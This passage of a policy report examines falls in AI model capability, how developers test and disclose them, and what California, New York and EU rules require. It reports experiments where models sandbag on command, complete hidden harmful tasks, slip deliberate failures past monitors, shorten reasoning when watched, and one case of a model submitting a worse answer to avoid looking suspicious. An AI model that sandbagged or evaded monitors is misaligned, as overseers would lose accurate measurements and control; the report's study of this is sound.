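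Anthropic avoids part of this problem by running some biological tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse. But a model can also underperform without refusing outright, as an experiment in the Opus 4.8 card illustrates. SHADE-Arena gives an agent an ordinary task and a harmful one to complete in secret. With reasoning on, Opus 4.8 completed the harmful task in 20% of runs. After Anthropic trained it further on successful runs from a different test, the rate rose to 52%.

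The extra training did much less to help the model avoid detection. It completed the harmful task unnoticed in 2.5% of runs, up from 1.3%, but the increase was not statistically significant. So the original test was a reasonable guide to the model's stealth but greatly underestimated how often it could complete the task.

Much of that underestimate probably arose because Opus 4.8 often declined the harmful task. At maximum effort, it attempted the task in about 33% of runs, compared with about 90% for Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only completion rates could mistake these refusals for a lack of ability.

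Underestimating a model's ability matters because developers choose safeguards partly based on measured ability. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 much less capable at hacking than Mythos 5, so it gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Those two models are better at hacking than Sonnet 5, which leaves some room for error if the tests underestimated Sonnet 5.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview also had a wide margin. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of trials on a test of attacking Firefox, against 70.8% for Mythos Preview. For the two models to be equally capable, poor elicitation would have to be hiding a great deal of Opus 4.8's ability. Anthropic also tests several snapshots and looks at trends during training, which could expose a final version that scored oddly low. Astra's laboratory test had no such margin, because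 whether the model fell above or below the threshold depended on how refusals were counted.

An unexplained drop on a harmless test can also reveal a problem with how developers test dangerous abilities. In a business game, Opus 4.8 earned about half as much from its vending business at maximum effort as at high effort. If long reasoning can make a model worse at long tasks, a hacking test run only at the highest setting, which OpenAI uses for its capability assessments, could underestimate the danger. Anthropic and Andon Labs investigated the poor result in the game, and their investigation gives testers a reason to try several settings.

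### Sandbagging that monitors miss

A model might also score badly on purpose. Anthropic worries most that a model could recognise a test of dangerous abilities and underperform to avoid the extra safeguards that a high score would bring.

To test whether it could detect sandbagging, OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform deliberately. It adapted a 2025 design by Li and colleagues, using 400 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and 50 tasks from Monorepo-Bench, an internal coding benchmark. Each model attempted every question and task three times.

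OpenAI tested the models under four conditions. In the control condition, the models received the ordinary test. In the other three, OpenAI told them to underperform and either said nothing about monitoring, mentioned that a monitor would read their reasoning, or told them to avoid detection. On WMDP, both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told them to underperform.

OpenAI then measured how many of the deliberate failures each of two monitors caught. One read only the model's reasoning and looked specifically for sandbagging. The other was the first layer of OpenAI's system for monitoring misbehaviour in deployed models, and it had access to the whole record except the instruction to sandbag. The table gives the results for models told to avoid detection.

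| Test | Monitor | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Sandbagging monitor | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| WMDP | Production monitor | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Monorepo-Bench | Sandbagging monitor | Did not sandbag | 0% |
| Monorepo-Bench | Production monitor | Did not sandbag | 2.1% |

The production monitor caught almost none of Astra's deliberate failures on WMDP and fewer than half of those on the coding test, even when Astra had no instruction to hide them. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

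The WMDP score fell by about 16 points, more than five standard errors, which is too large a drop to be due to chance. But a significance test cannot show whether a model has lost knowledge or is hiding it, and in this case the monitors mostly could not tell either.

Comparing scores across tests may help a little in detecting sandbagging. If a new model got worse at questions about dangerous biology while improving at ordinary biology, that would deserve an investigation. This is one reason to explain even a small fall like GPT-6.2's on its biological tests. But a model could also sandbag just enough to match its predecessor, leaving no drop to notice.

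The experiment shows what Astra can do when told to, and some evidence suggests that it is not inclined to do so by itself. Mentioning the monitor did not make it hide its sandbagging. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. The UK AI Security Institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research in tests that did not prompt it to.

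Other results are less comforting. In a separate test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy computer service. When OpenAI also mentioned that a monitor would read Astra's reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed some attacks that it would otherwise have caught. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at maximum effort, Astra also wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Apollo therefore does not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as strong evidence about the model's alignment.

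### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Astra has much more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following rules about how they wrote their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can follow such rules may also be able to leave evidence of misbehaviour out of its reasoning.

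Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, under this condition, Astra can solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. When OpenAI asked the model to secretly solve hard mathematics problems during coding work, a monitor with access to the full record always noticed. This suggests that a plan requiring long reasoning would probably be visible. Deliberately getting a multiple-choice question wrong takes little planning, so the finding is less reassuring about sandbagging than about elaborate sabotage.

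A model could in principle distort tests of monitorability by changing how easy it is to monitor, which would make the monitor look more or less reliable than it is. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable on a set of coding tasks, the monitor caught less of its cheating, but Astra could not make itself easier to monitor when asked.

OpenAI released Astra because Astra behaved better than Sol in alignment tests, and because the company regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. It says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it does not state the limit in the card.

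### Anthropic's check of 780 transcripts

Section 6.4.1 of the Opus 4.8 card describes a "lightweight" search for cases where the model sandbagged without being told to. Anthropic took 780 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities: 240 on AI research, 500 on biological risk using a helpful-only version of the model, and 40 on predicting the behaviour of modified viruses. Mythos Preview scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of sandbagging, such as refusals and deliberate mistakes, and separately for anything else that seemed concerning.

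A researcher read the five transcripts that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for general concern. In four, the model was weighing conflicting demands in the task. In the fifth, it wrote the same trivial line of code hundreds of times, blamed an editor glitch and then completed the work properly. Anthropic found no clear signs of deliberate sandbagging.

How reassuring this is depends on how much sandbagging the grader would have caught. For a search that finds nothing, a rough 95% upper limit on the true rate is:

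Upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × d)

Here n is the number of transcripts and d is the share of cases the grader detects. If Mythos Preview catches every case, sandbagging in more than about 0.4% of transcripts is unlikely. If it catches 11%, roughly the best OpenAI's monitor could do when Astra was hiding, the limit rises to 3.5%. Anthropic doesn't give a detection rate in this section. It could estimate one by adding transcripts of a model it had told to sandbag.

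The rate is probably higher for Opus 4.8 than for Astra, because Opus 4.8 reveals more in its reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, it mentioned the secret task in about 93% of runs at maximum effort, even though it knew that a monitor could read its reasoning. The figure for Mythos Preview was about 21%, so the same clean result would be weaker evidence about that model.

Earlier tests found one possible case. According to thezvi, Opus 4.7 came across the exact answer to a problem but did not submit it because doing so would have looked suspicious. Mythos Preview had done something similar. Opus 4.7 was apparently not trying to hide a dangerous ability, but it still chose to give a worse answer than it could have.

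### Abilities that protect users

Some abilities keep users safe, so a model that gets worse at them is more dangerous to its users. An agent that recognises a fraudulent supplier protects its user's money, and one that resists prompt injection can protect both the user's data and money. Opus 4.8 got worse at both, but Anthropic mentioned only the decline in resistance to prompt injection in the system card's executive summary.

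Ability and safety already overlap in the same card. For its alignment assessment, Anthropic gave models small, misleading programs and asked what value a setting would have. To answer correctly, a model had to trace the setting through several files. Opus 4.7 was wrong 25% of the time, and Opus 4.8 was always right. This is a coding skill, but Anthropic treats it as honesty and diligence because a lazy guess can mislead the user. If a later model's error rate rose back to 25%, the drop in ability would belong in the safety part of the card.

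A drop in ability is more likely to matter for safety when users would not notice the failure in time. A user whose agent cannot open a spreadsheet finds out at once and loses a few minutes. But if the agent pays a fraudster or confidently reports figures based on faulty data, the user may find out only after the damage is done. Drops that make such failures more common deserve an explanation even when they are small.

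### Drops that reveal a trade-off

A lower score can also be a side effect of making a model safer in some other way. Opus 4.8 lost business skills when Anthropic removed training that had contributed to dishonesty. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview got slightly worse at the questions in a social bias test where the text gives enough information to answer. According to thezvi, Anthropic blamed overcorrection, saying the models sometimes rejected the right answer because they were trying to avoid stereotypes.

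In both cases, readers who saw only the higher honesty score or the lower bias score could mistake the change for pure progress. They also need to see the drop in ability that came with it. This information is also useful to other developers, who may be about to make the same change.

Sometimes a gain in ability comes with a loss of safety. OpenAI found that, during training, Astra became better at controlling its reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down. OpenAI is still looking for the cause.

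### Reducing hacking ability on purpose

In the Opus 4.7 launch post, Anthropic mentions in parentheses that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities. It was preparing for a wider release of models as strong as Mythos Preview and wanted to try new safeguards on a less capable model first. The post does not explain how Anthropic tried to reduce these abilities or whether it succeeded.

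The test results are inconclusive. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote in the system card that Opus 4.7's cyber abilities were "roughly similar" to those of Opus 4.6. Both models scored 96% on Cybench, a set of security challenges. On CyberGym, the score fell by 0.7 points, less than half a standard error on a test of 1,507 tasks. But the rate of partial success in attacking Firefox rose from 22.8% to 45.2%. The Opus 4.8 card gives a lower figure for Opus 4.7, 35.2%, which is still an increase.

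*Two Red Bars. Read the chart end to end* called the CyberGym fall deliberate, and the launch post partly supports this. Anthropic did try to weaken Opus 4.7's hacking skills, though it says it did so for safety. The model improved by 10.9 points on a difficult coding benchmark, so its cyber scores might also have risen without the intervention. Measuring the intervention's effect would require a version of the model trained without it.

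Later attempts to hold back this ability had limited success. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 5, as it had from Opus 4.8, but that the model's hacking ability rose anyway as it became generally more capable. On a test using open-source software, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities in 79.4% of cases, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. It was much worse than Mythos 5 at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, succeeding on 4 challenges while Mythos 5 succeeded on 13.

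Safeguards had a much clearer effect. With them off, Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the flaws in CyberGym, up from 73.1% for Opus 4.7. With them on, it reproduced 1.0%, down from 7.1%. The model had become better at hacking, even though its score with safeguards fell. A card that gave only the scores with safeguards on would show a large drop but not the increased danger from anyone who got past them. Anthropic reports both pairs of scores, so readers can easily see its intention and the remaining risk.

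Developers should report intended reductions for the sake of legitimate users as well. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic for an exemption from some of the blocks, but an exemption cannot restore a skill that training has removed.

### Which drops are a matter of product quality

These reasons cover some of the drops described so far, but by no means all of them.

| Drop | Reason to treat it as safety information |
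|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 in the vending business | Easier to defraud; side effect of a change meant to reduce dishonesty |
| GPT-5.4 asking for missing health information less often | Users may act on advice that does not fit their case |
| GPT-6.2 on biological tests | The score may underestimate the model |
| Opus 4.7 on CyberGym | Anthropic had tried to reduce the ability |
| Opus 4.7 on BrowseComp | None known |
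| Opus 4.8 on scientific charts | None known |
| Gemini 4 Carbon on RiemannBench | None known |

The last three are matters of product quality. Customers still need to know about them, but a launch post or a benchmark table would be enough.

Finding the cause of a drop can change which group it belongs to. If the BrowseComp fall came from a fault in the search tools or a limit on the length of runs, the same problem could have lowered scores on tests of dangerous research that used the same setup. Only the developer can easily check this, so it should look for the cause of a large drop before deciding that the drop is unrelated to safety.

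## What laws, codes and company policies require

California and the European Union now require developers to report on their most capable models, but neither explicitly requires them to tell the public when a new model is worse than its predecessor at ordinary work. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest. Developers who sign it must describe how each new model differs from their others, but they send that description to a regulator and might never publish it.

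| Text | Status in December 2026 | When a report is due | Who sees it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | At the release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | In force | Before the model goes on the EU market | The EU's AI Office and companies that build on the model, on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
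| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | In force for developers who signed it | Before the model goes on the EU market | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | None of its own |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | In force, voluntary | Every 3–6 months, and for a "significantly more capable" model | The public, with redactions | None |

In the United States, the duty to publish a report currently comes from state rather than federal law. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and the frontier AI bills before Congress are not yet law.

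### California's transparency report

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier models, which the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A model trained with less is exempt, however capable it is. Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the law requires a particular system card. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition.

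When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, or a system card that contains the same information. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists the required contents: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework.

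The list doesn't include scores for coding or office work, the previous model's results, or an account of what got worse. Anthropic could delete the benchmark section from its cards and still comply. The legislature mentions protecting consumers and advancing competition in its findings, but a customer choosing between two versions of a model would learn little from the required contents.

SB 53 requires developers to disclose general restrictions on a model's use. The block on biology queries in Fable 5 at launch was arguably such a restriction. If so, the law more clearly required disclosure of the block than it would have required disclosure of a lower biology score. But "general restrictions" may refer only to terms of service.

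The definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly every performance drop described so far. It requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The listed crimes include theft by false pretence, so the definition could cover an agent that cheats its customers out of more than $1 billion, but not one that loses its owner's money to a fraudulent supplier.

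### What counts as "substantially modified"

SB 53 requires a developer to publish another report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing frontier model. The law does not define the phrase, but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer could count a severe loss of ability. But the framework is about catastrophic risk, so a developer is more likely to count only changes that could increase it.

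This leaves most changes to a product outside the law. None of the three faults in Claude Code altered the model's weights, so it would be hard to argue that any of them produced a substantially modified model. Gradual change is another gap, because a series of small declines may never cross a developer's threshold if the developer compares each update only with the one before.

SB 53 may have required a separate report for a model variant such as GPT-5.4 Pro, depending on whether the variant was above the computing threshold and whether OpenAI's framework classes such variants as new, substantially modified or neither.

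Anthropic has supported a similar trigger for updating published documentation, and argues that lying about compliance with a safety framework should be illegal. The trigger would be more useful to customers if developers stated in their frameworks which kinds of change require an update, with examples.

SB 53 sets no date for updating a model's report unless the developer releases a substantially modified version. The developer must review its framework once a year and publish any material change to it, with a justification, within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets from its reports, and these could include an explanation such as "we removed this training". The developer would then have to describe the kind of information it had redacted and keep the full text for five years.

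### New York from January 2027

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments moved the act's starting date to 1 January 2027, so it is not yet in force.

The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies most of California's reporting rules, including the computing threshold, the contents of the report and the undefined phrase "substantially modified". A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer decides what that phrase covers, while California requires only a description. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than California's 15 days, but the definition excludes a model's ordinary failures at work.

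The most important difference for capability drops is that New York is setting up an office that can make rules. The office may consider requiring developers to publish additional information that would "facilitate safety and transparency". It could use this power to require the previous model's scores, at least on tests related to safety, without a new act. A rule requiring scores on scientific charts or web searches would be harder to justify.

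Developers will also have to file a statement with the office every two years, and sooner if the information in it changes materially. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, not changes to its models.

### Documentation under the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to nearly all general-purpose models, including many that are too small for the American laws to cover. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, and give companies that build products on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

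That second duty is the best legal basis for requiring disclosure of a drop in performance, because it covers limitations of any kind, including those unrelated to weapons or hacking. A company that makes purchasing software can hardly understand its model's limits if nobody has told it that the model pays fraudulent suppliers.

A developer can meet this duty by describing a limitation without mentioning that the previous model did better. A warning that "the model may be deceived by dishonest counterparties" would have been true of both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so a customer could not have learned from it that Opus 4.8 was much easier to defraud. The duty also doesn't specify how much detail to give. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the headings of the standard documentation form, which include licensing, technical specifications, intended uses,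 training data and energy use. The form has no heading for benchmark results or for changes since the last model.

The Code's transparency chapter, published in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025), commits developers who sign it to keeping this documentation up to date. They must record material changes and keep the documents for at least ten years. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that build on the model can request the documentation and any necessary clarification, and should normally receive them within 14 days. The Code encourages developers to publish the documentation but does not require it.

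A business customer in this position therefore has a right that ordinary users lack, to ask the developer whether the limitations have changed if its agent gets worse after an upgrade. The developer might still answer with the standard form, so the customer would do better to ask about the specific task and version.

### Model Reports under the EU Code

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. A signatory may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the AI Act would still apply to the company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's minimum standard for managing risk went far beyond industry practice at the time.

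Before releasing such a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. In the chapter, the European Commission (2025) sets out the contents in much more detail than the American laws do. Several items would cover drops or their causes:

- The report must describe the model's capabilities and training at a high level, and how these differ from those of the developer's other models. For Opus 4.8, that should include the removal of the business training. For Opus 4.7, it should have included the training itself, which Anthropic left out of the training section of its public card.
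- It must contain all test results relevant to systemic risk, whether they rose or fell. GPT-6.2's slightly lower scores on biological tests would belong here.
- It must describe every safety mitigation and its limitations. Anthropic's attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training would probably count as one.
- It must include information needed to judge whether mitigations still work. The Commission's own example is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read, which resembles OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra.
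- It must list the topics the model should refuse and provide the system prompt. The AI Office could therefore see an instruction to keep answers short, but not that the instruction had lowered a coding score.

The first item is the only general duty in any of these texts to compare a new model with earlier ones, and it applies equally to gains and losses. But the term "high-level" gives the developer a lot of discretion, so a single sentence saying that the new model codes better and negotiates worse might be enough.

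The Commission also requires developers to report how scores compare "across the model versions". This probably doesn't require them to report the predecessor's score, because the chapter's glossary defines versions as variants of one model, such as those with different tools or safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would fit that description better than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Developers must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These samples could help the AI Office interpret a low score. In Astra's laboratory test, for example, they might show that the model had refused many questions it could answer. The glossary lists large sample sizes, statistical significance and repeated runs as ways to show that a result is accurate.

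A drop in performance on agentic tasks can count as a source of systemic risk, because the Commission's list of risky tendencies includes "lack of performance reliability", alongside deception and power-seeking. If an unreliable agent controlled part of a power grid, its developer would have good reason to analyse the weakness. A vending agent that buys too much stock poses no comparable danger, so its developer could note the problem and leave it out of the risk analysis.

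### When a Model Report needs updating

A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because of material changes in the model's abilities or changes in the tools or products around it. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Each update needs a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why, which is more than OpenAI gave when it replaced Astra's HealthBench scores.

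The wording covers declines as well as improvements, but only if they weaken the case that the model is safe. Claude Code's memory bug was a material change for programmers, but it did not help anyone build a weapon, so Anthropic would have had no reason to update a Model Report.

Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a model they have already assessed. A developer can release several models in six months. Anthropic released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 between April and July 2026.

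Lower scores help a model qualify as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer decides whether a model qualifies partly by checking that its benchmark performance is comparable with that of the safe model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, the weaker model, it can rely on its Opus work for Sonnet too.

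This exemption avoids much pointless testing. But the developer of a qualifying model doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report or provide a six-monthly update, so a fall in ability can reduce what the developer has to publish. The exemption also depends on the low score being accurate. If the model was sandbagging, or the developer had tested it badly, the exemption would reduce scrutiny of a model that especially needed it.

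For other models, developers publish a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive information from it. The AI Office normally gets the full text by the release date, but it may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer sends an interim report. European officials may therefore know about a drop in performance that customers haven't been told about.

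### Company safety policies

At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The report describes these frameworks as plans for tests and safeguards that developers intend to adopt as their models become more capable. They therefore have little relevance when a new model is less capable than its predecessor.

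Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It requires a Risk Report on all the company's public models every three to six months. Between those reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a new model if it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public. Anthropic decides whether a model meets this condition. Opus 4.8 was less capable overall than Mythos Preview, so it probably did not meet it.

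Each new model is compared with all previously analysed models, so a developer can't avoid the rule by making many small improvements. Eventually one model will be far enough ahead of those already analysed for the rule to apply. Small declines never trigger the rule, however many there are.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Under that promise, a model that was no better than Opus 4.5, or worse, would not have needed a report.

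Risk Reports include the results of ability and alignment tests for each model they cover. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together to avoid repetition, so a joint assessment could easily leave out a difference between two versions. The policy does require an account of noteworthy changes to safeguards, whether they strengthen or weaken them. That account could include both of the classifier changes that Anthropic made to Fable 5 in July and August, but as changes in risk, not in product quality.

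Anthropic's policy mentions system cards several times but doesn't say what they must contain. The company's promise to publish a card with every model comes from its older page on model reporting. Neither document commits Anthropic to reporting regressions, so it explained the vending result voluntarily.

OpenAI's and Google's policies are also about dangerous abilities. The current versions in November 2025 were OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025), according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). OpenAI's thresholds trigger safeguards, so the small fall in GPT-6.2's biological scores had no consequences, because the model stayed in the High category. A fall on an office benchmark is even less likely to have consequences, because OpenAI has no threshold for office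 work.

### Rules that respond mainly to gains

Company policies and laws favour reports of improvement in different ways. Anthropic's policy requires a report only when a model's abilities increase. The American laws require one for any new frontier model, but the report has to cover abilities that have become dangerous and does not have to cover those that have become worse.

| Text | What a large gain can lead to | What a large drop can lead to |
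|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A new report, if the developer counts it as a substantial modification | The same in principle, though a developer is less likely to count it |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Updated documentation | Updated documentation |
| EU Code, safety chapter | A full risk assessment and an updated report | A line on how the model differs, and possibly lighter reporting |
| Anthropic's policy | A published risk analysis | Nothing |

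This bias is reasonable for rules about catastrophes, since a weaker model can usually do less harm. The California legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

The weakness of all these texts is that they rely on the developer's own measurements to show whether a model has become more or less capable. Refusals and sandbagging can distort those measurements, as OpenAI's tests of Astra showed. A rule that also required developers to explain large unexpected drops on dangerous-capability tests would catch some of these errors with little extra work. The Code partly does this by requiring developers to provide all relevant results and describe how they elicited the model's full ability.

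Lawmakers have less reason to extend rules on catastrophic risk to ordinary drops in product quality. Such drops resemble undisclosed changes to other business software, which customers usually handle through contracts, their own tests and general commercial law.

### Misleading statements

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, the management of that risk, or a large developer's compliance with its own framework. The RAISE Act's ban has the same limits. Neither ban covers the Opus 4.8 card's claim that the model was better "across nearly all evaluations", and that claim was accurate.

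The bans could matter if a developer used a low score as evidence of safety. OpenAI published both the unadjusted and adjusted scores for Astra on the laboratory questions. If it had published only the unadjusted score and called the model safe, without mentioning the refusals, that could well have been a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

The bill exempts honest mistakes if they are reasonable. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators added this good-faith exception during the bill's passage. The exception is hard to object to, because without it a developer might avoid publishing any result that could later need correction. It would protect an error like Anthropic's mislabelled Fable 5 figures, even if the figures had concerned a catastrophic risk.

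A developer can also create a stricter duty for itself. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so if it promised there to explain every large drop in performance, that promise would be enforceable. This gives developers a reason not to make the promise. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so breaking the policy would not automatically break the law.

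General laws against misleading advertising still apply, and the RAISE Act expressly leaves other legal duties in place. Advertising laws are most likely to help when a company makes a specific false claim, such as saying that a new model beats the old one on every test. A case based on silence about one bad result among dozens is much weaker, especially if the result is in a public system card. A customer would probably have to show that the result was important to buyers and that omitting it made the overall message misleading.

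### Enforcement

In California, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a fine for large developers that make a banned statement, break their own framework, or fail to publish a compliant document or report an incident. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also publish a basic report, but this section sets no fine if they don't.

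Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation before passing the bill. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. A missing or late card for a covered model is now a fairly clear violation if the developer hasn't published the information elsewhere. An incomplete card is a violation only if it omits something the statute lists, and the statute doesn't list lower vending scores.

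New York's Attorney General will have similar powers from January. The RAISE Act gives customers no right to sue under it.

The EU can impose much larger fines, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* expected the AI Office to enforce the rules gradually, concentrating on some areas first. An unexplained drop on an agentic benchmark would be an unlikely first case. The Commission would have to show that the developer's documentation left companies without a proper understanding of the model's limitations.

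Company policies depend on the company to enforce them. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches anonymously, the board receives quarterly updates on these reports, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board but can choose whether to tell the public.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering. It judged the risk minimal. It also extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six.

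Outsiders still need evidence that a developer withheld a bad result. The Code helps by barring signatories from retaliating against independent testers who publish their findings and follow basic rules. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, though legislators removed its protections for contractors. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. An employee who knew only that a model had become worse at spreadsheets would get little help from these protections.

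## Proposed reporting standards and a worked entry for a drop

No law clearly requires developers to tell the public about an ordinary drop in a model's ability, so better reporting currently depends on voluntary standards. Researchers and government institutes have proposed several since 2025. None focuses on drops, but together they contain most of what a good entry for a drop would need.

### What the proposals ask about changes between versions

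Audit cards, which record the context of a test, include "obsolescence criteria" that define in advance what would make a result out of date. Staufer and colleagues give three examples: substantial fine-tuning, a change in the system's components and a change in how people use it. If Anthropic had listed a change in the default effort level as a criterion, it would have had to mark its coding results as out of date when it lowered Claude Code's default in March 2026. The criteria identify outdated results, but they don't require anyone to publish the new result beside the old one.

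*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) asks more directly whether anyone ran the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and whether the published results came from a version other than the released one. It also asks how the developer deals with "file-drawer" risks, meaning that unwelcome results stay unpublished. An honest answer to this would show whether Google had a Vending-Bench 2 score for Gemini 3.1 Pro that it left out of the card.

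These questions belong to a long framework that Reuel and colleagues drew from 52 earlier papers. Their public website applies only part of the framework and uses results that developers and others have already published, so it can flag missing settings or conflicting scores but can't find a test run that nobody reported.

In a Hazard-Aware System Card, developers give each safety hazard a number, and they publish a new version of the card when they fix one. Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate this with an invented health chatbot that gives dangerous advice when users ask about celebrity wellness trends. Version 1.3 of its card names the hazard, summarises the fix and lists the parts of the system that changed.

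The same example shows how a drop could go unreported. The entry for version 1.2 records an adjustment to make the chatbot faster and notes that no safety components were affected. Anthropic could have described Claude Code's lower default effort in almost the same words without telling customers that the answers had become slightly worse. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also recommend recording a date, a reason and the change in test scores for each change to a model. This would reveal such a drop if the scores included tests of ordinary ability.

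*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. It is meant to give outsiders enough information to judge how good a test was. It would apply to GPT-6.2's slightly lower biology scores but not to a drop in coding or business skills.

The draft guide AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers ordinary benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026, describes the guide's three parts: choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

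The network's guide distinguishes producing answers from scoring them. Testers comparing two versions should always score the answers in the same way, but the prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the best that each model can do. In the vending simulation, Opus 4.8 earned 73% less than Opus 4.7 when both ran at maximum effort, but 47% less when each ran at its own better setting. A card should give both figures, because the first describes what happened to a customer who kept the same setting and the second is a fairer measure of lost ability.

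The guide does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves out agentic tests, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It is therefore least helpful with drops like the vending result. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton on the NIST draft, argues that the draft should also tell testers to measure reliability, because accuracy alone is not enough. On Toolathlon, for example, Opus 4.8's average rose slightly while the number of tasks it solved every time fell.

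### Who has adopted them

| Proposal | Main question about versions | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit cards | What would make this result out of date? | No major developer appears to have adopted them |
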